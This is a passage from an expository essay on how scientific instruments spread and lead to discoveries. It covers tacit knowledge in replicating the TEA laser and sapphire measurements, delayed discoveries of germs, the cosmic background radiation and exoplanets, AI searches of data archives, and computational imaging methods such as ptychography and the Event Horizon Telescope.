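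Franklin has the stronger argument about Weber, mainly because of the data taken four hours apart. A calibration pulse depends on an assumption about what a wave looks like, but the mismatched data were an accidental blank sample that should have contained no signal, and Weber's analysis found one. Collins is right, though, that finding nothing proves little until people agree on what the detector could have found, and that agreement took about six years for Weber's bars.

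The regress is therefore mainly a problem when nobody can imitate what an instrument detects, or measure or check it in another way. Galileo's doubters faced a milder version until they saw the same moons through other people's telescopes. Instruments with an obvious output, such as lasers, avoid the regress but can still be very hard to copy.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

Collins studied the TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric". Gas lasers are more powerful at higher pressure, but a current through dense gas tends to collapse into a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending very short pulses of current across the tube instead of along it. It had a laser working early in 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in 1970.

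Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to in the summer of 1971. He interviewed scientists at all of them, and later at five North American laboratories that had shared the technique. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it or hired someone from it.

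The articles left out the length of a wire. A person working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the top electrode. A lead that long had too much inductance, or resistance to a sudden change in current, for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, whether or not they knew why the distance mattered.

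Visitors could also learn things that were wrong. One source laboratory gave equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be very precise. A British group found such electrodes impossible to make, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one with electrodes made from aluminium banister rail.

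Scientists sometimes withheld information deliberately. The British university groups saw one another as competitors, and a few scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article shows you have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) adds that scientists can pass on such knowledge through personal contact.

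His example is a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after something sets it vibrating. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material that rings for a long time, because its vibrations stay close to one pitch and interfere less with the signal. The quality factor, *Q*, expresses this. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second and its vibration starts at size *A*₀, then after *t* seconds the size is

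A = A₀ exp(−πft / Q)

Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million for about 20 years. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, and none got above about 50 million. A crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second would lose about a third of its amplitude in 20 minutes with the Moscow value, and 95 percent with the best value from elsewhere.

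Some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures, and others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals. But errors in this measurement nearly always make the reading too low, because a crystal can lose energy through its support, the clamp or the remaining air, while very little could keep it ringing longer by accident. A high reading was therefore more believable than a low one, so the regress did not arise.

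In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The physicist left a sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it, but their highest reading was only about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. The Glasgow physicists still believed him, because they had watched him work. He came back with another crystal in June 1999, and after a further week they measured more than 100 million. One of them later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

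Much of what they learned was simple:

- Glasgow had pumped air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run. The Russian stopped at half that time, because a rough vacuum was good enough for everything but the final measurement.
- He hung the crystal on a very short loop, which was less likely to pick up its vibration.
- He used fine silk thread where Glasgow had used steel piano wire.
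- He greased the thread with pork fat, or by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Some people's skin turned out to work better than others', and the Glasgow notebooks began to record whose grease was on the thread.
- He kept making tiny changes for days after the readings had settled, when the Glasgow group would have accepted the result.

An Australian group reported in July 1999 that it had independently repeated the Russian result, so personal contact was not the only way to repeat it. Contact still worked fairly quickly, since Glasgow succeeded within a year of the first visit.

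### Can people write it down?

Almost everything in that list is now in print, which is a good argument that tacit knowledge is mostly data nobody has recorded. Collins's categories partly support this. Scientists may hide a trick, not realise that a visitor needs to hear about it, or do something important without noticing. A full enough record would contain all three kinds of knowledge, and could come from cameras and sensors or from the logs of AI systems that operate instruments.

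The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology shows how much ordinary information goes unrecorded. From 2013 to 2020, its members tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that they couldn't design a full protocol for any experiment from the original paper alone. The missing details were mostly plain facts, such as catalogue numbers, cell density or the day of a measurement. The original authors were very helpful for 41 percent of the experiments, but were no help or did not reply for 32 percent. The project completed 50 of the 193 experiments.

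The case for bodily skill starts from examples like Polanyi's cyclist. To stay upright, a cyclist who begins to fall must steer into the fall, in a curve that is gentler at higher speeds. Physics gives the exact relation, but knowing it doesn't help anyone ride. Greasing the silk thread was a little like that. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. A Glasgow physicist could judge by eye that the band of grease on the crystal was slightly too thin, but he couldn't state the right amount.

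Somebody could presumably weigh the grease, or build a device to apply it. This would make the physicist's skill unnecessary without putting it into words, and Collins lists such ready-made methods among the ways difficult experiments become routine. He also thinks scientists need not decide whether some skills are impossible to describe. New experiments always go through a period when nobody fully understands them, and during that time some of the knowledge passes only from person to person. In estimating how long an instrument will take, the length of that period matters more than whether the knowledge could ever be written down.

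### Protocols, videos and kits

More detailed instructions help, but they don't remove the problem. A later article on the TEA laser included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American group that decided to follow it first telephoned the authors, and changed the electrode material as a result. In the cancer project, other scientists reviewed the protocols before the work began, often after the original authors had filled in gaps. Even so, 67 percent of the protocols needed changes once the experiments started, and the teams could make only 41 percent of those changes.

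One trial suggests that sending laboratories a kit makes an experiment easier to reproduce. *Breaking the reproducibility barrier with standardized protocols for plant–microbiome research* (Novak, Andeer and colleagues, 2025) describes how five laboratories on three continents grew the same grass with the same bacteria in sealed plastic chambers. The organisers sent out the chambers, seeds, bacteria and filters, with a detailed protocol and annotated videos. Only 2 of 210 sterility tests failed, and the same species dominated the roots in every laboratory when it was present, making up about 98 percent of the bacteria there. Plant growth still varied somewhat, probably because the growth chambers differed in light and temperature, and any two laboratories disagreed on between 7 and 23 of the 60 chemicals measured.

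The trial shows that five laboratories can get matching results with a kit, but not how much the kit helped, because no laboratory worked without one. One laboratory also did all the sequencing and chemical analysis, which removed another source of variation. The trial also can't separate the effect of the videos from that of the kit. Video should be good at showing how much care a step takes, which is hard to describe in writing, but it leaves out whatever the person filming didn't think worth recording.

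Open hardware goes further than a protocol by publishing the complete design. People in several countries, including Tanzania, have built the OpenFlexure Microscope from a 3D-printed body and ordinary off-the-shelf parts. This approach suits instruments that are hard to build because of the shape of their parts. It would have helped with the capacitor frame of the TEA laser, but much less with the grease on the silk. There seem to be few good measurements of how video or open designs affect replication. Researchers could test this by giving some laboratories the text alone and others the text with a video or a kit.

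Collins proposes a much easier improvement, that scientists report how hard the work was. In his imaginary example, a result took 17 months and 165 runs the first time and now takes about seven runs per sample. With that information, a laboratory that has failed ten times would know whether to give up.

### From one laboratory to many

Personal contact is a slow way to spread an instrument, because the few people who understand it have to do all the teaching. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that demands for talks and visits stopped his development work for a year.

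A commercial version puts much of the knowledge into the machine. Canadian laboratories licensed the TEA laser to two firms and gave them engineers' drawings and continuing advice. By the time Collins wrote, only one British laboratory had bought a commercial model, after failing to build its own. That laboratory lacked experience. A person who had built the simplest type before could make another in a few days. Price was a smaller obstacle to building one, since the equipment cost £500 to £2,000 and most of it was already standard in laser laboratories.

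For larger instruments, price matters more. The best cryo-electron microscopes cost several million dollars, so many biologists use them at shared centres, where permanent staff run the machines and train visitors. Because the staff have the skill, each visitor has less to learn. Visitors get little time, though. Smidt notes that a physicist may get only a few hours at a synchrotron, a large ring that produces intense X-rays. That is enough for a routine measurement, but the Glasgow group could never have tried 20 ways of hanging a crystal in that time.

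Manufacturers usually get involved after someone has shown that the instrument works. In 1976 Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a history of 111 innovations in four kinds of instrument: the gas chromatograph, the nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, the ultraviolet spectrophotometer and the transmission electron microscope. He credited an innovation to users if they had invented it, built a prototype and used it before any company sold it. By this measure, users were responsible for all four original instruments, 82 percent of the major improvements and 77 percent of all the innovations he could trace. The companies mainly made the instruments more reliable and easier to use and manufacture.

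The sample contains only innovations that companies sold successfully, so it can't show how many good prototypes never left the laboratory. But it suggests that the first working version of a new instrument will probably come from scientists who want to use it. Those scientists have little reason to spend years making it work for strangers, and if no company does so either, the instrument may stay in the few laboratories whose members have learned from its inventors.

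## Instruments that existed long before their discoveries

Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a cloth merchant in Delft, reported seeing bacteria through a microscope in 1676, but he kept his best lens-making method secret. Nobody proved that bacteria cause disease until 1876. If discoveries wait on instruments, that two-hundred-year gap needs explaining, as do the shorter gaps between astronomers having suitable instruments and using them to recognise the radiation left over from the early universe and to find planets around other Sun-like stars.

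### Microscopes and germs

Leeuwenhoek's microscopes each had a single tiny lens between two metal plates. The strongest surviving one magnifies 266 times and can still separate details 1.35 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) apart. Many bacteria are about 1 µm wide and several µm long, so this resolution was just enough to see them. Robertson (2023), in *Antoni van Leeuwenhoek 1723–2023*, reports filming bacteria through replicas.

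To see the whole lens without opening the microscope, Cocquyt, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Neutron tomography of Van Leeuwenhoek's microscopes*, used neutrons, which pass through brass. They found a glass ball 1.3 millimetres across with a thin stem attached. A ball of diameter *D* made of glass with refractive index *n* has a focal length of

f = nD / 4(n − 1)

With *n* = 1.52, the focal length is 0.95 millimetres. By convention, magnification is 250 millimetres divided by the focal length, which gives 263, very close to the measured figure.

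Robert Hooke, who carried out experiments for the Royal Society in London, had published this way of making a lens, by melting the tip of a glass thread until it forms a ball, in 1678. Cocquyt and colleagues credit the lens's quality to careful work and a well-chosen hole in the plate, which blocked the badly focused light as Galileo's masks did. No microscope did better until the 1830s, when makers combined two kinds of glass in achromatic lenses, which remove most of the coloured fringes.

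The skill did fade in between. The botanist Nehemiah Grew failed to repeat Leeuwenhoek's observations, and Hooke needed three attempts. Lane (2015) recounts in *The unseen world* that Hooke found single lenses a strain on the eyes, and that later microscopists preferred instruments with several lenses, which were easier to use but gave worse images. So for over a century, few people could have seen bacteria clearly. But the recipe was in print and cheap to follow, and more people would probably have followed it if they had thought anything important depended on it.

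Some people did suspect that living things caused disease. Robertson (2022), in *The vanishing link between animalcules and disease before the 19th century*, found a 1677 letter to the Royal Society suggesting that tiny creatures in the air might cause infections. In 1722 the French doctor Jean-Baptiste Goiffon argued that the cause of plague must be alive. He reasoned that a grain of salt loses its power when divided a thousand times, but plague spreads from a small beginning through a whole country, so its cause must multiply.

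Leeuwenhoek disagreed. In 1677, a student had brought him fluid from a man with a venereal disease. It was full of what looked like moving creatures. These were sperm, and Leeuwenhoek found them in healthy males too. Seeing something in a patient doesn't show that it caused the illness, and a better lens would not have solved that problem. In 1720, Richard Mead, a leading London physician, dismissed living contagion as "grounded upon no manner of Observation".

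The rival theory, that foul air from decaying matter caused disease, also worked fairly well. The science writer Thomas Levenson, whom Lanese interviewed in *Vaccine rejection is as old as vaccines themselves*, points out that it led people to clean up cities, which did help.

Poor lenses were probably not the main obstacle, because proof came decades after lenses improved in the 1830s. French physicians saw rods in the blood of sheep with anthrax in 1850, but Robert Koch, a country doctor in Prussia, didn't show that the rods caused the disease until 1876. Koch grew them in a drop of fluid from a cow's eye, moved a little to a fresh drop, and repeated this several times. If each transfer carried over a hundredth of the drop, eight transfers would leave one part in 10¹⁶ of the original blood. Mice injected with the last drop still died of anthrax. The experiment tested Goiffon's argument,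 and everything it needed was obtainable in 1722 except, perhaps, a microscope comfortable enough for weeks of work.

Other germs were harder to identify than anthrax. The tuberculosis bacterium is thinner and nearly transparent, so Koch needed synthetic dyes to find it in 1882. His group separated one kind of bacterium from the many harmless ones around it by growing them on solid jelly, where each kind forms its own spot. Stains and solid cultures count as instruments too, so these discoveries still depended on new instruments long after the microscope was invented. Anthrax is better evidence against the importance of instruments, because identifying its cause mainly required an experiment that somebody could have done much earlier.

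### The cosmic background radiation

In 1948 the physicists Alpher and Herman predicted the cosmic background radiation and put its temperature at about 5 kelvins (K, degrees above absolute zero). The modern figure is 2.73 K. Several people measured the radiation, or nearly did, before Penzias and Wilson in 1965.

| Year | Observer | Wavelength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Andrew McKellar | 2.6 mm | 2.3 K |
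| 1946 | Robert Dicke's group | 1 to 1.5 cm | Below 20 K |
| 1955 | Émile Le Roux | 33 cm | 3 ± 2 K |
| 1957 | Tigran Shmaonov | 3.2 cm | 4 ± 3 K |
| 1961 | Edward Ohm | 12.5 cm | 3.3 K that Ohm could not explain |
| 1965 | Penzias and Wilson | 7.35 cm | 3.5 ± 1 K |

McKellar didn't use a radio receiver. Molecules of cyanogen, a carbon and nitrogen compound, drift between the stars and absorb starlight at slightly different wavelengths depending on whether they are rotating. At a temperature *T* in kelvins, the ratio of molecules in the first rotating state to those at rest is

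n₁ / n₀ = 3 exp(−5.45 / T)

The ratio of cyanogen molecules in the first rotating state to those not rotating is 0.28 at 2.3 K and 0.41 at 2.73 K. Without any radiation to excite them, nearly all the molecules would not be rotating. McKellar's 2.3 K was closer to the true temperature than Penzias and Wilson's figure, as *A determination of the cosmic microwave background temperature using Galactic molecules* (2024) points out, but in 1941 there was no theory to connect it with. Fred Hoyle, who rejected the idea of a hot beginning, later used McKellar's result as an argument against Gamow, according to *Understanding Big Bang Nucleosynthesis* (2021). Hoyle thought Gamow's universe would be warmer. *A Century of Cosmology* objects that he ignored published calculations that fitted the measurement.

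NASA's *Big Hiss Missed by Others* gives the usual explanation for the other near misses, which is that Le Roux and Shmaonov had the right data but no theory to make sense of them. The data were also weak. The average of their two results, weighted toward the more precise one, is 3.3 ± 1.7 K, only two standard errors above zero. Ohm's excess was no more convincing, and *The Beginning and Evolution of the Universe* (2007) defends his decision not to emphasize it. Even people who were looking for the radiation missed it in his paper. The Soviet physicist Yakov Zel'dovich took Ohm's measurements to mean that the sky was colder than 1 K, and concluded that the universe had not begun hot.

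An antenna picks up noise from the air, the ground and its own metal, and researchers must subtract all of it to detect three kelvins from the sky. Penzias and Wilson used Ohm's antenna, but they switched the receiver between the sky and a source of known temperature, cooled by liquid helium. Dicke had invented the switching method during the Second World War, and laboratories could buy machines for making liquid helium from the late 1940s. Somebody looking for the radiation could therefore probably have detected it by the early or middle 1950s.

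In *The First Three Minutes* (1977), Steven Weinberg asked why nobody had searched for the cosmic microwave background earlier. His experimental colleagues thought the measurement could have been made in the mid-1950s and perhaps even the mid-1940s. Gamow's group had hoped to explain the origin of all the chemical elements, and its theory lost credibility when it failed for the heavier ones. Theorists and radio astronomers also rarely talked, so the theorists didn't know what receivers could do and the astronomers didn't know there was anything to look for. But Weinberg thought the main reason was that physicists could not bring themselves to take any theory of the first few minutes seriously. Alpher and Herman, quoted in Physics Today's *Being true to our own imaginations*, suspected that Gamow's love of jokes made physicists even less likely to take the work seriously.

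Events at Princeton support Weinberg. Dicke independently thought of leftover radiation in about 1964, and his group was soon building a receiver to find it. Penzias and Wilson detected it first, by accident, but the Princeton group had its own measurement by early 1966, about two years after Dicke began to take the question seriously. Astronomers also returned to cyanogen and showed within seven months of the announcement that it gave the same temperature.

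### Planets in tight orbits

A planet pulls its star around in a small circle. As the star moves towards the Earth and away again, its light shifts slightly to the blue and then to the red. A spectrograph can measure this shift, which gives the star's speed along the line of sight. In 1952 the astronomer Otto Struve proposed using this method to look for giant planets very close to their stars, in a short paper reprinted in Cosmic Reflections' *Otto Struve & Exoplanets, 1952*.

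The star's speed is the planet's speed multiplied by the ratio of the planet's mass to the star's. Struve imagined a planet as heavy as Jupiter, orbiting its star at a fiftieth of the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would complete an orbit in about a day, moving at roughly 200 kilometres per second. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so a star as heavy as the Sun would move at 200 metres per second, which Struve thought the best spectrographs might just detect. Jupiter is much further out and slower, so it moves the Sun at only 12.5 metres per second, in a cycle that takes 12 years.

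Most astronomers expected other planetary systems to look like ours. Theory supported this, since giant planets seemed to need ice to form and ice survives only far from a star. Astronomers therefore thought that finding planets would take a precision of about 10 metres per second and a decade of observation. From around 1980 Bruce Campbell and Gordon Walker in Canada achieved about 13 metres per second and followed 21 stars for 12 years without finding a planet. In *Ultra-high precision radial velocity spectrometer*, Cochran, Smith and Smith described a Texan instrument meant to reach 1 metre per second, mainly to search for planets.

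In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz in Geneva announced a planet with at least half Jupiter's mass going round the star 51 Pegasi every 4.2 days. The planet's pull makes the star move at about 56 metres per second. Mayor and Queloz had about the same precision as Campbell and Walker, 13 metres per second, but they had 142 stars on their list instead of 21. Roughly one Sun-like star in a hundred has such a planet, so the chance of including at least one was 1 − 0.99¹⁴², or 76 percent, compared with 19 percent for Campbell and Walker.

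The astronomer Joshua Winn, quoted in Cosmic Reflections, thinks Walker would surely have found 51 Pegasi's planet in the 1980s with enough telescope time to observe more stars, and that others probably could have found it in the early 1960s. The first claim is convincing, but the second looks too optimistic. With *N* measurements, each uncertain by *σ*, the uncertainty in the size of the star's motion is about *σ*√(2/*N*). If *σ* was 200 metres per second, even 200 spectra of 51 Pegasi would have left an uncertainty of 20 metres per second, and the observer would not have known which of a hundred stars to choose.

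A heavier planet would have been much easier to detect. Tau Boötis, a star visible to the naked eye, has a planet that pulls it back and forth at up to about 460 metres per second, in a 3.3-day cycle. Two dozen spectra might have shown that motion by 1960, although the star's fast spin blurs its spectral lines. A lucky observer who took Struve seriously could have found a planet 35 years early, while a systematic survey would have found one about ten years early.

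### A check before building anything new

An old unanswered question, or a stall in discoveries, can suggest that a field is waiting on an instrument when in fact nobody has looked properly with the ones it has. Before paying for a new one, a funder can ask for a list of what existing instruments could already detect but nobody has looked for:

1. Write down the smallest signal that the best existing instrument can detect, and the range of sizes, times or wavelengths it covers.
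2. List whatever would exceed that limit without breaking a known law of nature, even if current theory makes it unlikely.
3. For each item, find out who has looked, and whether their method would have shown it.
4. Estimate what it would cost to look.

In 1985, spectrographs could detect a planet if it moved its star by at least about 13 metres per second. Struve's planets would have moved their stars much faster than that, but hardly anyone had searched for them. Observing 100 stars 20 times each would have taken 2,000 exposures, or perhaps 100 nights on an existing telescope. The same list would also have shown that finding a planet like the Earth required a new instrument, because the Earth moves the Sun at only 0.09 metres per second.

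For the background radiation, the check would have shown that radio astronomers in 1955 were missing a cheap part. They could measure small differences between one part of the sky and another, but detecting a signal that is the same everywhere requires a reference of known temperature. To make one, they needed a flask of liquid helium and some careful plumbing, but no new telescope.

The check is less useful for questions about causes. Leeuwenhoek could have listed every creature his lens would show and still not known which made people ill.

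The backlog is also easy to exaggerate, because people remember the neglected ideas that turned out to be right. In the nineteenth century, astronomers spent decades looking for Vulcan, a planet inside Mercury's orbit that would have explained an oddity in Mercury's motion. No law of nature ruled it out and their telescopes could have shown it, but it wasn't there. The fourth step matters because a search with long odds is worth a few nights but may not be worth a career.

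### What AI could find in the backlog

Searching existing data avoids most of the slow steps in developing an instrument, since nobody has to build anything. Old data have contained discoveries before. Geoffrey Marcy and Paul Butler in California had been recording the speeds of stars since 1987, but had not finished analysing them, partly because the analysis needed a lot of computing and partly because they expected planets to take years to show. Within about three months of the news from Geneva, they announced two planets of their own. Astronomers later found that the Hipparcos satellite had recorded a planet crossing the star HD 209458 several times in the early 1990s, years before anyone knew the planet existed.

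AI systems can read far more of the literature than any astronomer, and can run this kind of search on many archives at once. In 2017 Christopher Shallue of Google and Andrew Vanderburg of the University of Texas trained a neural network on signals from the Kepler space telescope that people had already classified. The network helped them search data from 670 stars and find two planets that earlier searches had missed. But the signals from these planets were fainter examples of a familiar kind, while Struve had proposed looking for something that most astronomers didn't expect to exist.

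A model trained on the papers of 1990 would have encountered repeated claims that giant planets orbit far from their stars. It might have repeated this assumption, as Zel'dovich repeated an error in his reading of Ohm, or it might have found Struve's two-page paper and done the arithmetic. Researchers could test this by training a model only on text written before 1995 and asking it which observations astronomers had neglected. Asking what the laws of physics allow, instead of what is likely, should at least make the assumption easier to avoid.

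Archives have limits that no analysis can remove. A computer could not narrow Shmaonov's result of 4 ± 3 K, because the uncertainty came from the apparatus. Many observers kept only what they thought mattered, and some misread what they kept, as Hevelius did when he took Titan for a star. A computer can correct a misreading only if the record gives enough detail, such as the position and the date.

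Large searches also produce false alarms. Suppose a program tests 100,000 stars for 10,000 possible orbital periods each, which makes a billion tests. Physicists often require a signal so strong that noise alone would produce it only once in 3.5 million tests, but even by that standard, noise would produce nearly 300 false alarms here. Checking them would mean observing those stars again, and Walker was already short of telescope time.

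## New instruments from existing hardware by computation

Computation can let existing hardware show things it could not show before. In computational imaging, a computer calculates an image from measurements that are not images. The calculation can substitute for a strong lens, an expensive correcting part or a telescope too large to build.

This is possible because a detector records only part of the information that light or electrons carry. It measures how much arrives at each pixel but not the phase, which crystallographers also lacked. A lens also loses the finest detail in a sample, because that detail scatters light at angles too wide for the lens to catch. If the measurements overlap enough that each part of the sample contributes to several of them, a computer can often work out the missing information.

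### Ptychography step by step

Walter Hoppe proposed ptychography for electrons in the 1960s. A small beam shines on one spot of the sample, and a detector behind it records the diffraction pattern. The beam then moves by less than its own width and the detector records another pattern, until the overlapping spots cover the sample. A computer turns the patterns into an image as follows:

1. It starts with a guessed object, which can be blank.
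2. For one spot, it calculates the wave that would leave the guessed object, and the pattern this wave would make on the detector.
3. It keeps the calculated phases but replaces the calculated brightness with the measured brightness.
4. It calculates backwards from the corrected pattern to the sample, and adjusts the guessed object there.
5. It does the same at the next spot, and goes round all the spots again until the predicted patterns match the measured ones.

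The spots must overlap to provide enough measurements. For a rough count, suppose each pattern has as many pixels as the patch of sample that produced it. Each sample pixel has two unknowns, how much it weakens the wave and how much it delays it, but each pattern pixel gives only one number. Without overlap, there are twice as many unknowns as measurements. If every part of the sample contributes to four patterns, there are twice as many measurements as unknowns. A reconstruction with the wrong phases may then fit one pattern, but it usually won't fit the neighbouring ones.

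### A wide, sharp image from a weak lens

Most microscope users have to choose between a wide view and a sharp one, as *Fourier ptychography microscopy for digital pathology* explains. In *Wide-field, high-resolution Fourier ptychographic microscopy*, Zheng, Horstmeyer and Yang (2014) got both from an ordinary microscope with a weak 2× lens by putting a grid of LEDs under the sample.

The LEDs light up one at a time, each from a different angle. When the light comes from the side, some of the widely scattered light that carries fine detail enters the lens instead of missing it. Each picture is blurred but contains a different part of the detail, and neighbouring parts overlap by about 60 percent. The computer joins the parts with much the same loop of guessing and correcting.

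*Perturbative Fourier Ptychographic Microscopy for Fast Quantitative Phase Imaging* (2025) gives a formula for the finest spacing *d* that such a microscope can show:

d = 1.22λ / (NA of lens + NA of lighting)

Here *λ* is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, is the sine of the widest angle at which light enters the lens or reaches the sample. The 2× lens had an NA of 0.08, and the LEDs raised the total to 0.5. For red light of 0.632 micrometres (µm), *d* falls from 9.6 µm with light from straight below to 1.54 µm with the whole grid of LEDs. In a test, the microscope resolved lines 0.78 µm wide, which repeat every 1.56 µm.

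The sharp area covered about 120 square millimetres, and the image had about 0.9 billion pixels. An ordinary 20× lens is about as sharp but covers a circle only 1.1 millimetres across, which gives about 7 million pixels. The computer could also correct for a badly placed slide, which extended the depth in focus from 0.08 to 0.3 millimetres.

*Parallelized aperture synthesis using multi-aperture Fourier ptychographic microscopy* (2018) describes the method as exchanging experimental complexity for computation. Imaging is slow because the microscope has to take many pictures in turn and the LEDs at the edge of the grid are dim. The sample must be thin. The method also fails for fluorescent dyes, because a dye molecule gives off the same light whichever direction the lighting comes from.

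### Electron ptychography also needed a detector

Ptychography took much longer to exceed the resolution of the lenses in electron microscopes, because the cameras were not good enough. Most electrons pass almost straight through a thin sample, while the few that scatter at wide angles carry the finest detail. A camera has to record both the bright centre of the diffraction pattern and single electrons at its edge in the same exposure, and be fast enough for the whole scan to finish before the sample drifts.

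A group at Cornell University built a detector that could do this, with a range of a million to one between the strongest and weakest signals. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep sub-Ångstrom imaging of 2D materials with a high dynamic range detector*, used it to image a single layer of molybdenum disulphide. They reached a resolution of 0.39 ångströms (Å), compared with 0.98 Å for conventional imaging under the same conditions.

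That worked only for very thin samples, because in thicker ones an electron scatters several times. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Electron ptychography achieves atomic-resolution limits set by lattice vibrations*, treated a crystal 21 nanometres (nm) thick as 42 slices and calculated how the wave changed from one slice to the next. Columns of praseodymium atoms appeared with a blur of 0.28 Å. The atoms' own vibration accounts for 0.23 Å, and since separate blurs add as squares, the microscope's share is

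√(0.28² − 0.23²) = 0.16 Å

A perfect microscope would therefore reduce the total blur only from 0.28 to 0.23 Å.

In 2024 another group reached a resolution below 0.5 Å by using software instead of an aberration corrector, the expensive set of extra lenses that such resolution normally requires. *Electron Ptychography* (2025), a review, calls the result highly encouraging but too recent to show how widely the method will work.

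### Locating one molecule at a time

Biologists use fluorescent dyes to label particular molecules in a cell. A light microscope shows each glowing molecule as a blurred spot about 350 nm wide, so two molecules 20 nm apart merge into one spot. Single-molecule localisation microscopy solves this with dyes that switch on and off. At any moment nearly all the molecules are dark, and the few that glow are far enough apart to appear separately. The microscope records many frames as different molecules light up, and a computer finds the centre of each spot and plots all the centres as one image.

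Each photon lands at a random place within the spot. If the spot has a standard deviation *σ* and the camera collects *N* photons, the uncertainty in its centre is about

σ / √N

*Macromolecular tribology at flowing solid/liquid interfaces* (2026), which used the method on glowing defects in a thin flake, gives a *σ* of about 150 nm. With 900 photons, the uncertainty is 150/√900, or 5 nm. The median uncertainty measured in the paper was about 20 nm, since real emitters can be dim and background light adds error. *Functional super-resolution microscopy of fibers and polymers* also gives about 20 nm as the usual resolution.

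By the same formula, reaching an uncertainty of 1 nm takes 22,500 photons, and 1 Å takes 2.25 million. Duan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Localization Fluorescent Microscopy*, needed far fewer because they imaged emitters inside a crystal, where atoms can sit only at regularly spaced sites. Once the uncertainty is smaller than the spacing, the computer can quickly rule out all the sites but one. This works because the atoms in a crystal are known to be regularly spaced. Molecules in a cell are not, so a program that assumed they were would give very precise but wrong positions.

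Eric Betzig proposed locating molecules separately in 1995, but he needed a practical way to keep most of them dark, which was harder to develop than the algorithm. *From single-molecule spectroscopy to super-resolution imaging of the neuron* describes how researchers found that violet light could switch a fluorescent protein back on, and then made proteins and dyes that stayed dark for longer. Three groups published working methods in 2006.

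### A telescope the size of the Earth

A telescope's resolution is roughly the wavelength it observes divided by its width. The black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87 should cast a shadow about 40 microarcseconds across, less than the apparent width of a hair 400 kilometres away. At a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres, a telescope 11,000 kilometres wide has a resolution of about 24 microarcseconds, so resolving the shadow requires a telescope nearly as wide as the Earth.

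In April 2017 the Event Horizon Telescope combined eight existing observatories, from Hawaii to Spain and the South Pole. Each pair of telescopes measures one wave in the pattern of brightness on the sky, and the distance between the telescopes sets the wave's spacing. As the Earth turns, each pair measures more waves. Only seven of the telescopes could see M87, which gave 21 pairs and left most of the waves unmeasured.

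The air above each telescope also delays the signal by an unknown amount, which spoils the phases. Astronomers can cancel these errors by adding the phases around a triangle of telescopes A, B and C. If the errors are *a*, *b* and *c*, then

(φ_AB + a − b) + (φ_BC + b − c) + (φ_CA + c − a) = φ_AB + φ_BC + φ_CA

The sum is reliable even when none of the three phases is. But seven telescopes give 21 phases and only 15 independent sums, so some information is lost.

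The project also needed new equipment. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. II. Array and Instrumentation* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2019) lists atomic clocks, recorders that store 64 gigabits a second, and a system that made about 37 dishes in Chile work as a single telescope.

Many different images fit such sparse data, so the astronomers tried to find out which features depended on their own choices. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) describes how four teams practised on synthetic data, then made images without discussing them with one another, and all saw a ring. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) reports that the five teams imaging the black hole in our own galaxy were uncomfortable submitting a single image, so each submitted three.

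Makoto Miyoshi and colleagues disputed the M87 ring. When they let the image cover a wider patch of sky, the same data favoured one elongated bright spot. The best reply is better data from the array, which gained two more telescopes for its 2021 observations. *Horizon-scale variability of M87\* from 2017–2021 EHT observations* (2025) finds a ring 43.9 ± 0.6 microarcseconds across in 2017, 2018 and 2021.

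A separate group has since reanalysed the public data with a neural network that uses only quantities in which the telescopes' errors cancel. *Towards independent event horizon imaging of the supermassive black holes in M87* (Thyagarajan, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes the network, which they trained mainly on everyday photographs to avoid biasing it towards a black hole. They fixed its settings before using it on M87, and it recovered the right structure in seven of eight blind tests. *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87* (Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network found a ring 42.2 ± 1.5 microarcseconds in diameter. With the best data, the ring appeared regardless of how wide a patch of sky they allowed. With poorer data it was sometimes less clear, which may explain Miyoshi's result. The ring's thickness and the darkness of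 its centre varied with the method, so only the diameter and orientation are fairly secure.

### Faster images from trained networks

Ptychography normally takes hundreds or thousands of rounds of guessing and correcting. A neural network can learn to go from patterns to image in one step. In *PtyRANNOSAUR*, Loehr, Raja and colleagues (2026) trained one on 64 million simulated examples from 16,000 known materials. It resolved detail finer than 0.5 Å and produced images in about 5 seconds, compared with 30 minutes for a standard program. An operator could therefore see a result while the sample was still in the microscope and move to a better area.

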